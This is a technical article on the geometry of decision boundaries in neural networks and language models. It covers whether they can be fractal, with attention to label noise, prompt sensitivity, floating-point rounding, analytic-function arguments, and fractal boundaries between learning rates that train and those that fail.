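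The widest networks also fitted nearly all the mislabelled images, but with far fewer regions, so the need to fit those images doesn't fully explain the fragments. At width 10, a mislabelled image lay right beside the boundary of its region, while at width 64 it lay near the middle. These regions grew as the networks got wider, yet test error fell. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the extra error near the threshold came from fluctuations that the network didn't need in order to fit the data.

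Retraining the same network from a different random start also moved the fragments. Two runs agreed less near the threshold than at smaller or larger widths. At the standard width and with correct labels, two runs of ResNet-18 agreed at about 84% of points on these planes, compared with 75% for a small vision transformer. The ResNet results may therefore apply less well to transformers, the design that language models use.

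Very narrow networks also had smooth boundaries, because they could fit too little of the data to need many regions. So in this experiment boundaries were smooth, then fragmented, then smooth again as the networks grew. If language models follow the same curve, pretraining puts them on the narrow side of the peak in fragmentation, since they can't fit their corpus. Adding parameters without adding data would then bring them closer to that peak. Applying a result from small image networks with deliberately wrong labels to language models is a large extrapolation, but the result shows that larger models may have smoother boundaries only past the threshold where they can fit their training data.

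The choice of plane greatly affected the results. When the team drew planes through images with randomly shuffled pixels, they found large, nearly uniform regions. They explain that a function that varies gradually in a high-dimensional space is nearly constant almost everywhere, a fact that also underlies the law of robustness. A picture of a boundary far from real data can therefore make any network look smooth.

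### Gwern's case for much larger models

For over a decade, people have been able to search for and find tiny changes to an input that flip a neural network's answer, even though a person would hardly notice them. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) explains this weakness by proposing that a network divides its input space into pieces with flat boundaries, while the true boundary between two categories is curved. On this account, a network with too few pieces approximates the curve poorly, so many inputs end up right beside a boundary that should be farther away.

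A regular ten-sided polygon inscribed in a circle of radius 1 misses the circle by up to 0.049, and a hundred-sided one by up to 0.0005. In two dimensions, a few flat pieces are enough for a good approximation, but the number needed rises very quickly with the number of dimensions. Gwern takes Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimates to mean that networks for ImageNet need at least a hundred times as many parameters as they have. He suggests that a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, might need 100 trillion.

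He thinks such a model can't be trained in the usual way because it would need far more text than exists. At the 100 tokens per parameter that current models use, it would take $10^{16}$ tokens, nearly 700 times the 15 trillion in the earlier example. Training it this way might not help anyway, because if data and parameters grow in proportion, $n/p$ stays the same, and so does the law's minimum unless $d$ changes. This fits Gwern's impression that networks become less fragile with more parameters, but not necessarily when developers increase data and parameters together.

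He therefore proposes to train an enormous model on very little text, perhaps 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would rise and fall in cycles. Large steps are supposed to throw the model out of solutions that depend on memorised details, until it lands in one that generalises, much as in grokking. He expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training. Gwern rates his own confidence in the idea as "unlikely", and the steps in his argument have very different support:

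| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fitting noisy data smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters | A theorem, under the assumptions above |
| Networks are fragile because their boundaries have too few flat pieces | A plausible picture, but not part of the theorem, which also covers models with curved boundaries |
| Language models need around 100 trillion parameters | A guess based on image models |
| Large, cyclical learning rates on little data lead to a smooth solution | Delayed generalisation in tiny models; Gwern knows of essentially no attempts with large ones |

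The third step is especially shaky because it's unclear what $d$ should be for text. Suppose each of 100 million training words is one token, with an embedding of 16,000 numbers. If $d$ is 16,000, then $nd$ is 1.6 trillion, and a model of 100 trillion parameters is far larger than necessary. But the model predicts from all the preceding text. If that text is 1,000 tokens long, $d$ is 16 million and $nd$ is 1.6 quadrillion, so 100 trillion parameters is much too small. The intrinsic dimension of text would presumably give a lower figure than either. Until someone settles which $d$ to use, the law can't give a target size for language models.

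Gwern also suggests training a small image network for a long time with an unusual learning rate schedule to see whether it becomes robust, a test that would take little compute. If it did, the result would support his training method and weaken the claim that today's networks are fragile because they are too small.

### Rewording the question

The most natural small change a user can make to a prompt is to reword it. Earlier studies found that language models were very sensitive to this. In one case, labelling the options of a multiple-choice question with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models. *POSIX* (2024) argues that standard benchmarks don't account for this sensitivity, and proposes a sensitivity index that also counts changes in a model's confidence in the same response.

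Much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. Researchers often score multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, without letting it write an answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

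These two ways of scoring measure different boundaries. If a model is about to write "The answer is B", it may give the letter B a low probability as the next token. Rewording the prompt can change that probability and move the prompt across a boundary between tokens, even though the final answer stays the same. Hua and colleagues show that the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is much more stable than the boundary between tokens.

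Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. If a new wording turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy doesn't change. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12. The share was 88% for short factual questions and only 52% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

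A single rewording can still be unlikely to change the result. If every wording had an independent 2.6% chance of producing the less common result, 27% of questions would change at least once in 12 attempts. More likely, a minority of questions lie close to a boundary and change often, while most never change. This would also explain why the hard science questions were the least stable.

Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain these changes. In ordinary use, though, answers are sampled and can differ by chance. If a model says "yes" 60% of the time under both of two wordings, one answer to each will disagree 48% of the time, even though the rewording had no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, therefore sample many answers to each prompt. They measure how similar the answers to the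 original prompt are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers to the changed prompt. If the two sets of similarities differ by more than chance would explain, the change had a real effect. In one test, telling the model to act as someone in a medical job made little difference to its answers, while unrelated jobs changed them significantly. The method's p-values may be too small, though, because each answer is used in many of the similarities, which are therefore not independent.

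Better scoring has not eliminated the issue. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve a question's meaning can lower scores on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variation in performance. These figures are maximums, so they are compatible with the small average effects Hua and colleagues found.

We can't tell from these numbers whether larger models are more stable. The four open models that Hua and colleagues tested all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to reveal an effect of size. The other three came from companies that don't publish their models' sizes.

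### Context and size

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov compared models of different sizes within two families. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and added a short context before each question. Some contexts encouraged indulgence, for example by mentioning that the buyer had earned a small reward. Others were practical, such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason. The products and prices stayed the same.

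On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product after an indulgent context as after a practical one. Size had no consistent influence on this:

| Models | Effect of context on choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | Weaker in the two largest than in the two smallest |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) | About three times as strong in the largest as in the smallest |
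| GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Stronger on average than in the largest Qwen 3 |

Letting the four Qwen 3 models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect in any of them either, and it significantly increased the effect in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The opposite trends in Qwen and Gemma cast doubt on a general rule that larger models are less sensitive. Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training may cancel out any stability a model gains from size. Post-training differs between companies, so it could also explain the opposite trends.

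However, sensitivity to context is not always a fault. A buyer who wants a treat may prefer the better jam, and a good assistant should take that into account. Sun and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may react most because they infer what the user wants. A fairer test of robustness would use a context that should make no difference. The closest example in the study was whether the buyer paid with a gift card or from a bank account, since the buyer kept any unspent money either way. The gift card still made the models 36% more likely to choose the expensive product, but this was the smallest effect of the five kinds of context, compared with 248% for the reward.

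The choices were also orderly within each context. On average, doubling the expensive product's price relative to the standard one's made the models choose it 15 percentage points less often, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often. This looks more like a fairly regular boundary that moves when the context changes than one that breaks into fragments. But these results are averaged over hundreds of product pairs, which would hide any islands in the boundary for a single pair.

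## Can a single prediction have a fractal boundary?

None of the boundary pictures described so far covers enough magnifications to show whether a language model's boundary is fractal. For a single prediction, in which the model reads a prompt once and scores the next token, it can be shown mathematically that the boundary is not a fractal in exact arithmetic. It could still look like one over many scales, and rounding errors on a real computer can break it into hundreds of fragments.

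### The argument from exact arithmetic

Let $x$ be the list of all the embedding values in a prompt. Tokens $m$ and $n$ tie where

$$g(x) = z_m(x) - z_n(x) = 0$$

In many transformers $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that around every point it equals a power series in the coordinates of $x$. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for transformers whose activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer) is analytic. The rest of the calculation consists of sums, products, exponentials and division by a square root that a small constant keeps above zero, and combining analytic functions in these ways gives another analytic function. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) points out that the result covers the dense Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 models, which use all their parameters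 for every token.

An analytic function can't oscillate endlessly in a small space. Suppose the prompt moves along a straight line, such as the one from "apples" to "bananas", and let $t$ be its position. If $g$ is zero at $t_0$ but not along the whole line, the first nonzero term of the power series dominates nearby:

$$g(t) \approx c\,(t - t_0)^k, \qquad c \neq 0$$

This is zero only at $t_0$, so no other zero lies close by. If a bounded stretch contained infinitely many zeros, they would cluster around some point, which would itself be a zero with others arbitrarily close to it. That is impossible, so the stretch contains only finitely many zeros, and the answer can switch between "apples" and "bananas" only finitely often.

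Smoothness alone would not rule out a fractal boundary. The function $e^{-1/t^2}\sin(1/t)$, set to 0 at $t = 0$, has derivatives of every order, but its zeros at $1/\pi$, $1/(2\pi)$, $1/(3\pi)$ and so on accumulate at 0 and have a box-counting dimension of 1/2. The function isn't analytic at 0, because its power series there is zero even though the function is not zero nearby.

With $d>1$ coordinates, the zeros can form surfaces, not just isolated points. Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, gives a short proof that they can't fill a region. At every zero of $g$, either $g$ or one of its derivatives is zero and has a nonzero slope, so that function's zeros near the point form a smooth surface of dimension $d-1$. Countably many of these surfaces cover all the zeros of $g$, so the zero set's Hausdorff dimension, an alternative to the box-counting dimension, is at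 most $d-1$.

That doesn't quite rule out a fractal in the box-counting sense. A countable set has Hausdorff dimension 0 however its points accumulate, as with the zeros of $e^{-1/t^2}\sin(1/t)$. An appendix to *Truncation in Besov-Morrey and Triebel-Lizorkin-Morrey spaces* (2020) gives the stronger result. Only a limited number of smooth pieces can pass through a small region, so the box-counting dimension is also the whole number $d-1$.

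The model's actual boundary combines ties between about 11.5 billion pairs of tokens in Qwen-3's vocabulary, and includes each tie only where no third token scores higher. Neither the number of pairs nor this restriction can create a fractal. Sets defined by finitely many analytic equations and inequalities also split into smooth pieces, with only finitely many near any point, according to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026). Combining finitely many such sets gives a dimension no higher than the highest among them. The "boundary" can fill a whole region only if two tokens always tie, for instance because the model stores identical output weights for both, which makes $g$ zero everywhere. Even then, its dimension is a whole number.

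### Corners and jumps

Some networks use ReLU units, whose output has a corner at zero, so $g$ is not analytic. In a plain network of $n$ ReLU units, each unit is either on or off, so there are at most $2^n$ combinations. Each combination applies in a region with flat sides, and the scores are linear within that region. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes how the final softmax divides each region again, along flat surfaces where two classes have equal scores. The boundary therefore consists of finitely many flat pieces.

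In a transformer with ReLU units, the pieces are curved because attention multiplies and exponentiates its inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. When two experts tie for the last selected spot, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other. Jones notes that the output can then be discontinuous, so the answer can switch without the two leading tokens tying.

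Such a jump adds only finitely many new pieces to the boundary. With 2 of 8 experts active, there are 28 possible choices in each layer, so a model with 32 layers has $28^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{46}$, routing patterns per token. Within each pattern, the argument for dense models applies.

The concept of o-minimality, from mathematical logic, covers all these cases. A collection of sets is o-minimal if it is closed under operations such as unions, complements and projections, and if every set in it that lies on a line consists of finitely many points and intervals. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual parts of a transformer, including ReLU units, attention and top-$k$ routing, belong to such a collection. The paper uses this fact to prove that these networks can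 learn from a finite sample, but the same fact also implies that any straight line, even an infinitely long one, meets only finitely many answer regions.

A theorem in Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues' *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) limits the dimension of the boundary. The frontier of a set consists of the points outside the set that lie arbitrarily close to it. In an o-minimal collection, every set has a whole-number dimension, and its frontier has a lower dimension than the set itself. Every point on the boundary of the "yes" region belongs to the frontier of either that region or its complement. Both frontiers have a dimension of at most $d-1$, so the boundary does too.

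There are exceptions, but they don't affect standard language models. Bareilles and colleagues estimated from a survey of 400 activation functions that about 6% fall outside the theory because they use sine or cosine over an unlimited range. A sine wave crosses zero infinitely often on an infinite line, but only finitely often in any bounded part of it. The guarantee of Kratsios and colleagues also requires a fixed prompt length and a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't cover a model that feeds its output back into itself without limit.

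### Folding a line

"Finitely many pieces" can still be an enormous number. The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2x & \tfrac12 < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* builds the tent map from three ReLU units. The map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length, then folds it in half. Feeding the output into a second copy folds it again, so after $k$ folds the graph has $2^{k-1}$ peaks. If the network answers "yes" above a height of 1/2 and "no" below it, its answer switches $2^k$ times. Thirty folds give about a billion switches with 90 units. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses this construction to prove that some deep networks compute functions that much shallower ones can't approximate unless they are exponentially large.

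A slightly steeper fold makes the boundary look like a true fractal. Let $h(x)$ be the smaller of $3x$ and $3 - 3x$, apply it $k$ times, and answer "yes" where the result is at least 0. After one fold, the "yes" region is the interval from 0 to 1. The second fold removes the middle third of this interval, because $h$ is above 1 there and folding a value above 1 makes it negative. Each further fold removes the middle third of every remaining interval. Repeating this forever gives the Cantor set, a fractal of dimension $\log 2/\log 3$, or about 0.63.

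After 21 folds, there are about a million intervals, each $3^{-20}$ long. Covering their end points takes about $2^j$ boxes of side $3^{-j}$ for every $j$ up to 20, so a box count gives a dimension of 0.63 over more than nine decades. That is nearly as wide a range as Sohl-Dickstein covered for the boundary between successful and failed training. With smaller boxes, the count stops rising at about two million, the number of end points, and the dimension falls to 0. A network of 63 ReLU units can produce this pattern, so even a very long straight line on a box-counting plot doesn't prove that the detail goes on forever.

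Telgarsky also gives an upper limit. A ReLU network with $l$ layers and $m$ units in total divides any straight line into at most

$$2\left(\frac{2m}{l}\right)^l$$

intervals with different answers. For ten layers of 100 units, this is about $2 \times 10^{23}$. The theorem guarantees that the detail ends, but the limit is far too high to guarantee that it ends at a scale anyone could observe.

Depth creates this detail only if each copy of the tent stretches its input enough for the next copy to fold it. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers a tent reduced to a sixth of its height. Its output never reaches the point where the next copy would fold it, so repeating it only produces a single tent that keeps shrinking. The paper also proves that repeating the full-height tent requires weights whose overall size, by the paper's measure, grows exponentially with the number of folds.

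Training would have to find such weights, and networks usually end up much simpler than the limits allow. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) cites several studies in which typical networks had far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and after training. Those studies did not examine large language models, but they are a reason not to infer an intricate boundary from depth alone.

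Even very simple classifiers can have boundaries that appear fractal by some measures. *eDCF* (2025), which proposes a way of estimating dimension, reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from a fractal fern has a boundary of "fractal nature". Such a boundary is made of straight edges, so it follows the fern's shape only down to the spacing between the training points.

### What rounding does

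A real computer only approximates $g$, because it stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ apart, so adding $10^{-10}$ to 0.01 gives 0.01 again. The computed function is therefore a staircase rather than a smooth curve, and the theorems about analytic functions don't apply to it.

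Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured how a language model's final vector responds to tiny changes in its input. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For a step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $v$, they calculated

$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x) \rVert}{\epsilon}$$

where $f(x)$ is the final vector. In exact arithmetic, $D$ would settle at a fixed value as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and that value would depend on the direction. For one prompt it would be 615 in the most sensitive direction and almost 0 in the least sensitive one.

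The team found three regimes instead. The smallest changes disappear in rounding, so the output is identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes survive, but they set off rounding errors that grow from layer to layer and hide the real effect. In this chaotic regime, all directions look about equally sensitive. With much larger changes, such as $\epsilon = 0.1$, the real effect is bigger than the errors, and the differences between directions reappear.

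For the prompt examined most closely, the stable regime ended at around $10^{-10}$ in all 4,096 directions, with an average of $9 \times 10^{-11}$. This limit had no clear link to how sensitive each direction should have been. If the model's exact function had set the limit, it would have been much smaller in the sensitive directions.

Tests on questions from TruthfulQA (general knowledge) and AdvBench (harmful requests) also showed the staircase. When the researchers moved the input in tiny steps, most steps left the output unchanged, so the median change was exactly zero. A few steps caused jumps that were small but far larger than the step itself, so the average change divided by the step size was between 260,000 and 8.8 million.

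These jumps rarely change the answer, because the leading token is usually well ahead. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, its lead over the runner-up averaged between 0.62 and 0.98, and the minimum during the test matched the average to four decimal places. In the fourth, Llama on TruthfulQA, the lead averaged 0.54 and its minimum was 0.50. These figures are averages over 10 or 100 prompts, so a few prompts could have come much closer to a tie.

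### The map of a near-tie

To see what happens at a tie, Islam and colleagues began with the prompt "The capital of France is" and moved its embedding to a point where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. Around this point they drew three flat maps, each extending $10^{-8}$ in every direction from the centre, with a grid spacing of $10^{-10}$. They coloured each grid point by which of the two tokens won:

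| Directions spanning the map | Neighbouring points with different answers | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive and 2nd most sensitive | 16.1% | 861 |
| Most sensitive and 10th most sensitive | 16.3% | 866 |
| Most sensitive and least sensitive | 15.4% | 779 |

If a straight boundary split such a map into two regions, at most about 0.5% of neighbouring pairs of points would differ. Deciding each point by an independent coin toss would make 50% differ. The maps fall between these two cases, and their speckles are partly arranged in vertical streaks.

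In the paper's discussion, the team calls this pattern fractal geometry. But they drew the maps at only one magnification and didn't measure a box-counting dimension. The grid's full width is 200 times its spacing, or 2.3 decades, not much more than the range over which Lidar and colleagues' random rods looked fractal. A finer grid would also show little more detail, because changes much smaller than the grid spacing generally don't affect the output. The fragments therefore resemble a checkerboard more than a fractal.

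Several of the team's results point to rounding as the cause. When they switched to a coarser 16-bit format, the chaotic regime moved to larger changes, and in 64-bit arithmetic it moved to much smaller ones. Detail in the model's exact function would stay at the same scale whatever the precision. They repeated the sensitivity measurements in these formats, but not the maps. Averaging also removed most of the effect. A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave $D$ above 900, but averaging 100 measurements with slight random shifts gave about 600, close to the theoretical 615.

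The size of the steps also supports this explanation. A move of $10^{-8}$, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, changes each one by about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$. A coordinate near 0.01 would round back to its old value, and only much smaller coordinates would change. Even at the edge of the map, the computer therefore makes only part of the intended move.

Measurements by Jones suggest that the underlying function is smooth at larger scales. He calculated the derivative of a small Qwen2.5 model's average next-token embedding, weighted by probability, and compared it with estimates from steps of size $h$ in eight random directions. For a smooth function, the error of these estimates should shrink as $h^2$, and it did for steps between 0.01 and 0.0001. Fractal-like detail of any noticeable height at those scales would have disrupted this pattern. The best estimates were accurate to a few parts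 in a billion. Below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, rounding error dominated, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The test covered one point in one model, so other points could be rougher.

High sensitivity would not reveal a boundary's shape in any case. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) gives an example with two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread. If $r$ is the distance from the boundary, the ideal classifier's score is $\alpha r$ for some constant $\alpha$, which is equally sensitive everywhere. The probability it gives to one class is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$, which is most sensitive at the boundary. Both describe the same straight boundary. With more than two classes, the probabilities can even be less sensitive on a boundary than on either side of it. The very large values of $D$ that Islam and colleagues found are therefore evidence about rounding, not about the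 boundary's shape.

The maps are also too small to contain two different prompts. Meta distributes Llama 3.1 in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If two tokens' embeddings differed by one such step in one coordinate, they would be 3,000 times as far apart as the map is wide, and real tokens differ in many coordinates. Only a program that feeds embeddings directly into the model could move around within the map.

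Rounding can still affect ordinary text when a prompt produces a near-tie between two tokens, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and pick the other token. Islam and colleagues suggest this explains failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several cooperating models. They didn't test such systems, and those failures could have many other causes.

### A test that would decide the matter

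The easiest check would be to find the tie again in 64-bit arithmetic and repeat the near-tie map there. The 64-bit format has 29 more binary digits of precision, so its rounding steps are about 500 million times finer. If rounding caused the fragments, the roughly 800 regions should be replaced by a single, nearly straight boundary. If the regions remained, the model's exact function would have to be extraordinarily intricate at that scale.

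That would settle the cause of the speckles, but not whether the boundary looks fractal at the larger scales between real prompts. Researchers have done little to measure this. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020) noted that few researchers had applied fractal analysis to models' decision boundaries. Its method estimates a fractal dimension from blends of training examples instead of zooming in on the boundary.

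To test this, researchers could take three real prompts of the same length that lead to different answers and draw the plane through their embeddings, as Somepalli and colleagues did with images. They would start with the whole triangle between the prompts, then zoom in on a piece of the boundary and count boxes at each magnification, as Sohl-Dickstein did. They would repeat the series at another numerical precision and around many other prompts. They would also need to check the counting method on shapes of known dimension. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which examines training settings rather than single predictions, does this with a Sierpinski fractal and recovers its dimension of 1.585.

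The analytic argument guarantees that a dense model's boundary on such a plane reaches a dimension of 1 at sufficiently fine scales, so the experiment would measure how fine those scales are. If the dimension stayed between 1 and 2 over five or more decades of scale, and at the same scales in both precisions, the boundary would be fractal-like over that range, as in the 21-fold example. If the dimension fell to 1 within a decade or two of the distance between tokens, the boundary would be irregular or fragmented, but not fractal-like.

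## Can repeated steps make a boundary fractal?

A model computes each prediction with a fixed number of layers, so in exact arithmetic the decision boundary consists of smooth pieces. Training and text generation repeat a step many times, with no fixed limit, and repeating a smooth step forever can create a true fractal. Researchers have found fractal-like boundaries in training and chaos in some forms of generation, but nobody seems to have measured a fractal boundary between a language model's final answers.

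### Newton's method

Newton's method solves an equation by improving a guess again and again. For the equation $z^3 = 1$, each step is

$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \frac{z_n^3 - 1}{3z_n^2} = \frac{1}{3}\left(2z_n + \frac{1}{z_n^2}\right)$$

Starting from 2, the next guesses are 1.417, 1.111, 1.011 and 1.0001. If $z$ can be a complex number, which is a point in a plane, the equation has three solutions, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Any guess close enough to one of them soon reaches it. The starting points that lead to a given solution are its basin of attraction.

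The border between the three basins is a fractal rather than a set of straight lines, because $1/z^2$ is enormous near zero. Suppose three points start at a distance of 0.01 from zero, one to the right and the others 60 degrees to either side of it. The first step sends them about 3,333 units away, in directions 120 degrees apart. Each later step brings them about a third closer to zero, and after some twenty steps they arrive at three different solutions. Points that start in the same three directions but only a billionth of a unit from zero also reach three different solutions, after more steps.

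So every disc around zero, however small, contains starting points that lead to each of the three solutions. Three other points land exactly on zero after one step, nine after two, and $3^k$ after $k$. Each of these points has a small, distorted copy of the same pattern around it, so the border has detail at every scale.

This is consistent with the argument about single predictions. If we stop after a fixed number of steps and colour each starting point by the solution nearest its latest guess, the borders are finitely many smooth curves. They become fractal only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

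A fractal border makes the destination hard to predict. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes a way of measuring this that Grebogi and colleagues introduced. Draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each of many starting points, and call a point uncertain if its ball contains points with different destinations. The share of uncertain points shrinks as

$$f(\varepsilon) \sim \varepsilon^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = D - d$$

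where $D$ is the dimension of the space and $d$ the dimension of the border. For a smooth border in a plane, $\alpha = 1$, and knowing the starting point ten times more precisely makes the uncertain share ten times smaller. Grebogi and colleagues found $d = 1.8$ for a simple process in the plane with two possible end points. There $\alpha$ is only 0.2, and it takes 32 times the precision just to halve the uncertain share.

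Some people see Newton's method as a warning about categories in general. If the true boundary between categories were fractal, a model with a smooth boundary would misclassify some points. People tend to blame the model when its boundary is ragged because they picture categories as clusters with smooth lines between them.

Newton's basins show only that categories with fractal borders are possible. The basins are fractal because an endless process determines which one a point belongs to, and no such process determines whether a film review is favourable. A few real questions are closer to Newton's example. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) mentions a ship rolling in waves. As the waves get higher, the set of starting positions from which the ship stays upright develops a fractal edge. Showing that a category has such a border would require measuring it.

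### Learning rates that work and learning rates that fail

Training resembles Newton's method. In its simplest form, gradient descent, each step changes the parameters $W$ by

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t)$$

where $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a single parameter $w$ and the loss $cw^2/2$, a step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta c$. Training then succeeds if $\eta$ is below $2/c$ and diverges if it is above, so the border is a single number. In a real network, the curvature $c$ changes as the parameters move, and the border can be much more complicated.

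Sohl-Dickstein tested a tiny network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output, for a total of 272 parameters. He trained it on 272 random examples, with a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. Each pixel in his pictures represents one training run, usually of 500 steps, with one pair of learning rates. Every run used the same starting parameters and data. A picture has 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, so it took nearly 17 million runs. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, he scaled the loss to start at 1 and counted a run as successful if its last 20 values averaged less than 1.

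The fractal structure over more than ten decades of scale, mentioned in the first section, appeared under all six conditions he tested, with median box-counting dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. One of the six networks had no nonlinear units, but its training step was still nonlinear because the network's output depends on the weights of one layer multiplied by those of the other.

In another condition, each step used a random batch of 16 examples. Sohl-Dickstein was surprised that this noise didn't blur the fine detail. The result is easier to understand if every run drew the same batches in the same order, because neighbouring pixels would then differ only in their learning rates.

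Parts of the boundary are not fractal. When the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the last layer trains. Training is then ordinary linear regression, which has a simple threshold like the one for a single parameter. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom in and acknowledges that this biases the pictures, so the dimensions describe only the regions he picked.

With smooth units, the loss after 500 steps is an analytic function of the two learning rates. The boundary's detail must therefore end at some scale, as it does for a single prediction, but that scale is too small to resolve with 64-bit numbers.

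### The same experiment with a small transformer

In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi repeated the experiment with a small language model, a decoder-only transformer with two layers and 95,973 parameters. The model learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One learning rate applied to the attention layers and the other to everything else. Torkamandi trained the model with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and is much closer than plain gradient descent to what developers use for large models.

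The test for success was also stricter. The loss, measured as a fraction of its starting value, had to end below 0.4 and at least 0.1 below its early average, with little variation from step to step.

| Region of the map | Spacing between learning rates | Box-counting dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10^{-5}$ | 1.98 |
| Main | $10^{-8}$ | 1.97 |
| Main | $10^{-10}$ | 1.96 |
| Main | $10^{-11}$ | 1.98 |
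| Upper edge | $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ | 1.81 and 1.82 |
| Lower edge | not compared here | 1.58 and 1.54 |

A dimension of 1.98 means the boundary nearly fills the picture. Choosing the learning rates ten times more precisely would make the uncertain share only about 5% smaller. But random speckle would also have a dimension close to 2, so it would be worth repeating the main series at higher numerical precision to rule out rounding as the cause. Speckle is a less likely explanation for the dimensions of 1.5 to 1.8 at the edges.

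A run can fail this test without diverging. One failed run still produced mostly short English words, while another produced gibberish. Part of the boundary may therefore separate runs that learned enough from runs that learned a little too slowly, whereas Sohl-Dickstein's boundary separates runs that ended below their starting loss from runs that didn't.

Farid trained a one-block transformer by plain gradient descent with 56 different learning rates and found a simpler sign of a fractal boundary. In one of three repetitions, all the learning rates from 2.04 upwards failed. In the other two, rates from about 1.5 to 2.5 alternated between working and failing, and in one of these 2.47 worked although 1.68 failed. Farid notes that 56 points are too few to measure a dimension. It is still unknown whether the fractal boundary persists in larger transformers trained with Adam, and how its dimension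 depends on depth.

All of these boundaries separate training settings, not prompts or answers, so a person using a finished model cannot cross them. The pictures show only whether training worked, so every network on the successful side could still have smooth boundaries between its answers. The boundaries in the pictures matter more to engineers because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, the best learning rates are usually near the edge of failure, which makes them hard for an automatic search to find.

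### Reasoning traces that drift apart

When a model writes text, each token becomes part of the next input, so a small difference at the start could grow. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how quickly two nearly identical states separate. If they start a distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after $n$ steps is about

$$\delta_n \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda n}$$

until it becomes too large to grow further. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference of $10^{-10}$ reaches 1 after about 230 steps. A positive exponent in a process that stays within bounds and never repeats is the usual sign of chaos.

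In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for such growth in a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They shifted the embeddings of a prompt by a tiny random amount, generated text with greedy decoding, and compared the result with other runs from the same prompt. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the difference between their hidden states could even shrink. At some point the tokens differed, and the two texts then quickly separated.

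This differs from smooth exponential growth because, as long as both runs choose the same token, they append the same embedding to their input, which removes any difference at that position. The original difference survives only because the altered prompt is still in the context.

Jaca and colleagues confirmed the role of the prompt by limiting the model's attention to a window of recent tokens. With a medium-sized window, the runs never separated, because identical tokens filled the window before the altered prompt could change any of them. With a large enough window, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs separated after a delay.

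Two runs from slightly different prompts can separate even if the difference between them doesn't grow steadily. Suppose that at each token there is a 0.5% chance that the top two candidates are so close that the altered prompt swaps them. Then 63% of pairs would separate within 200 tokens and 99% within 1,000, even if the difference never grew before the swap. Jaca and colleagues consider the separation a sign of chaos, but report that exponential curves fitted it poorly and that they could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent.

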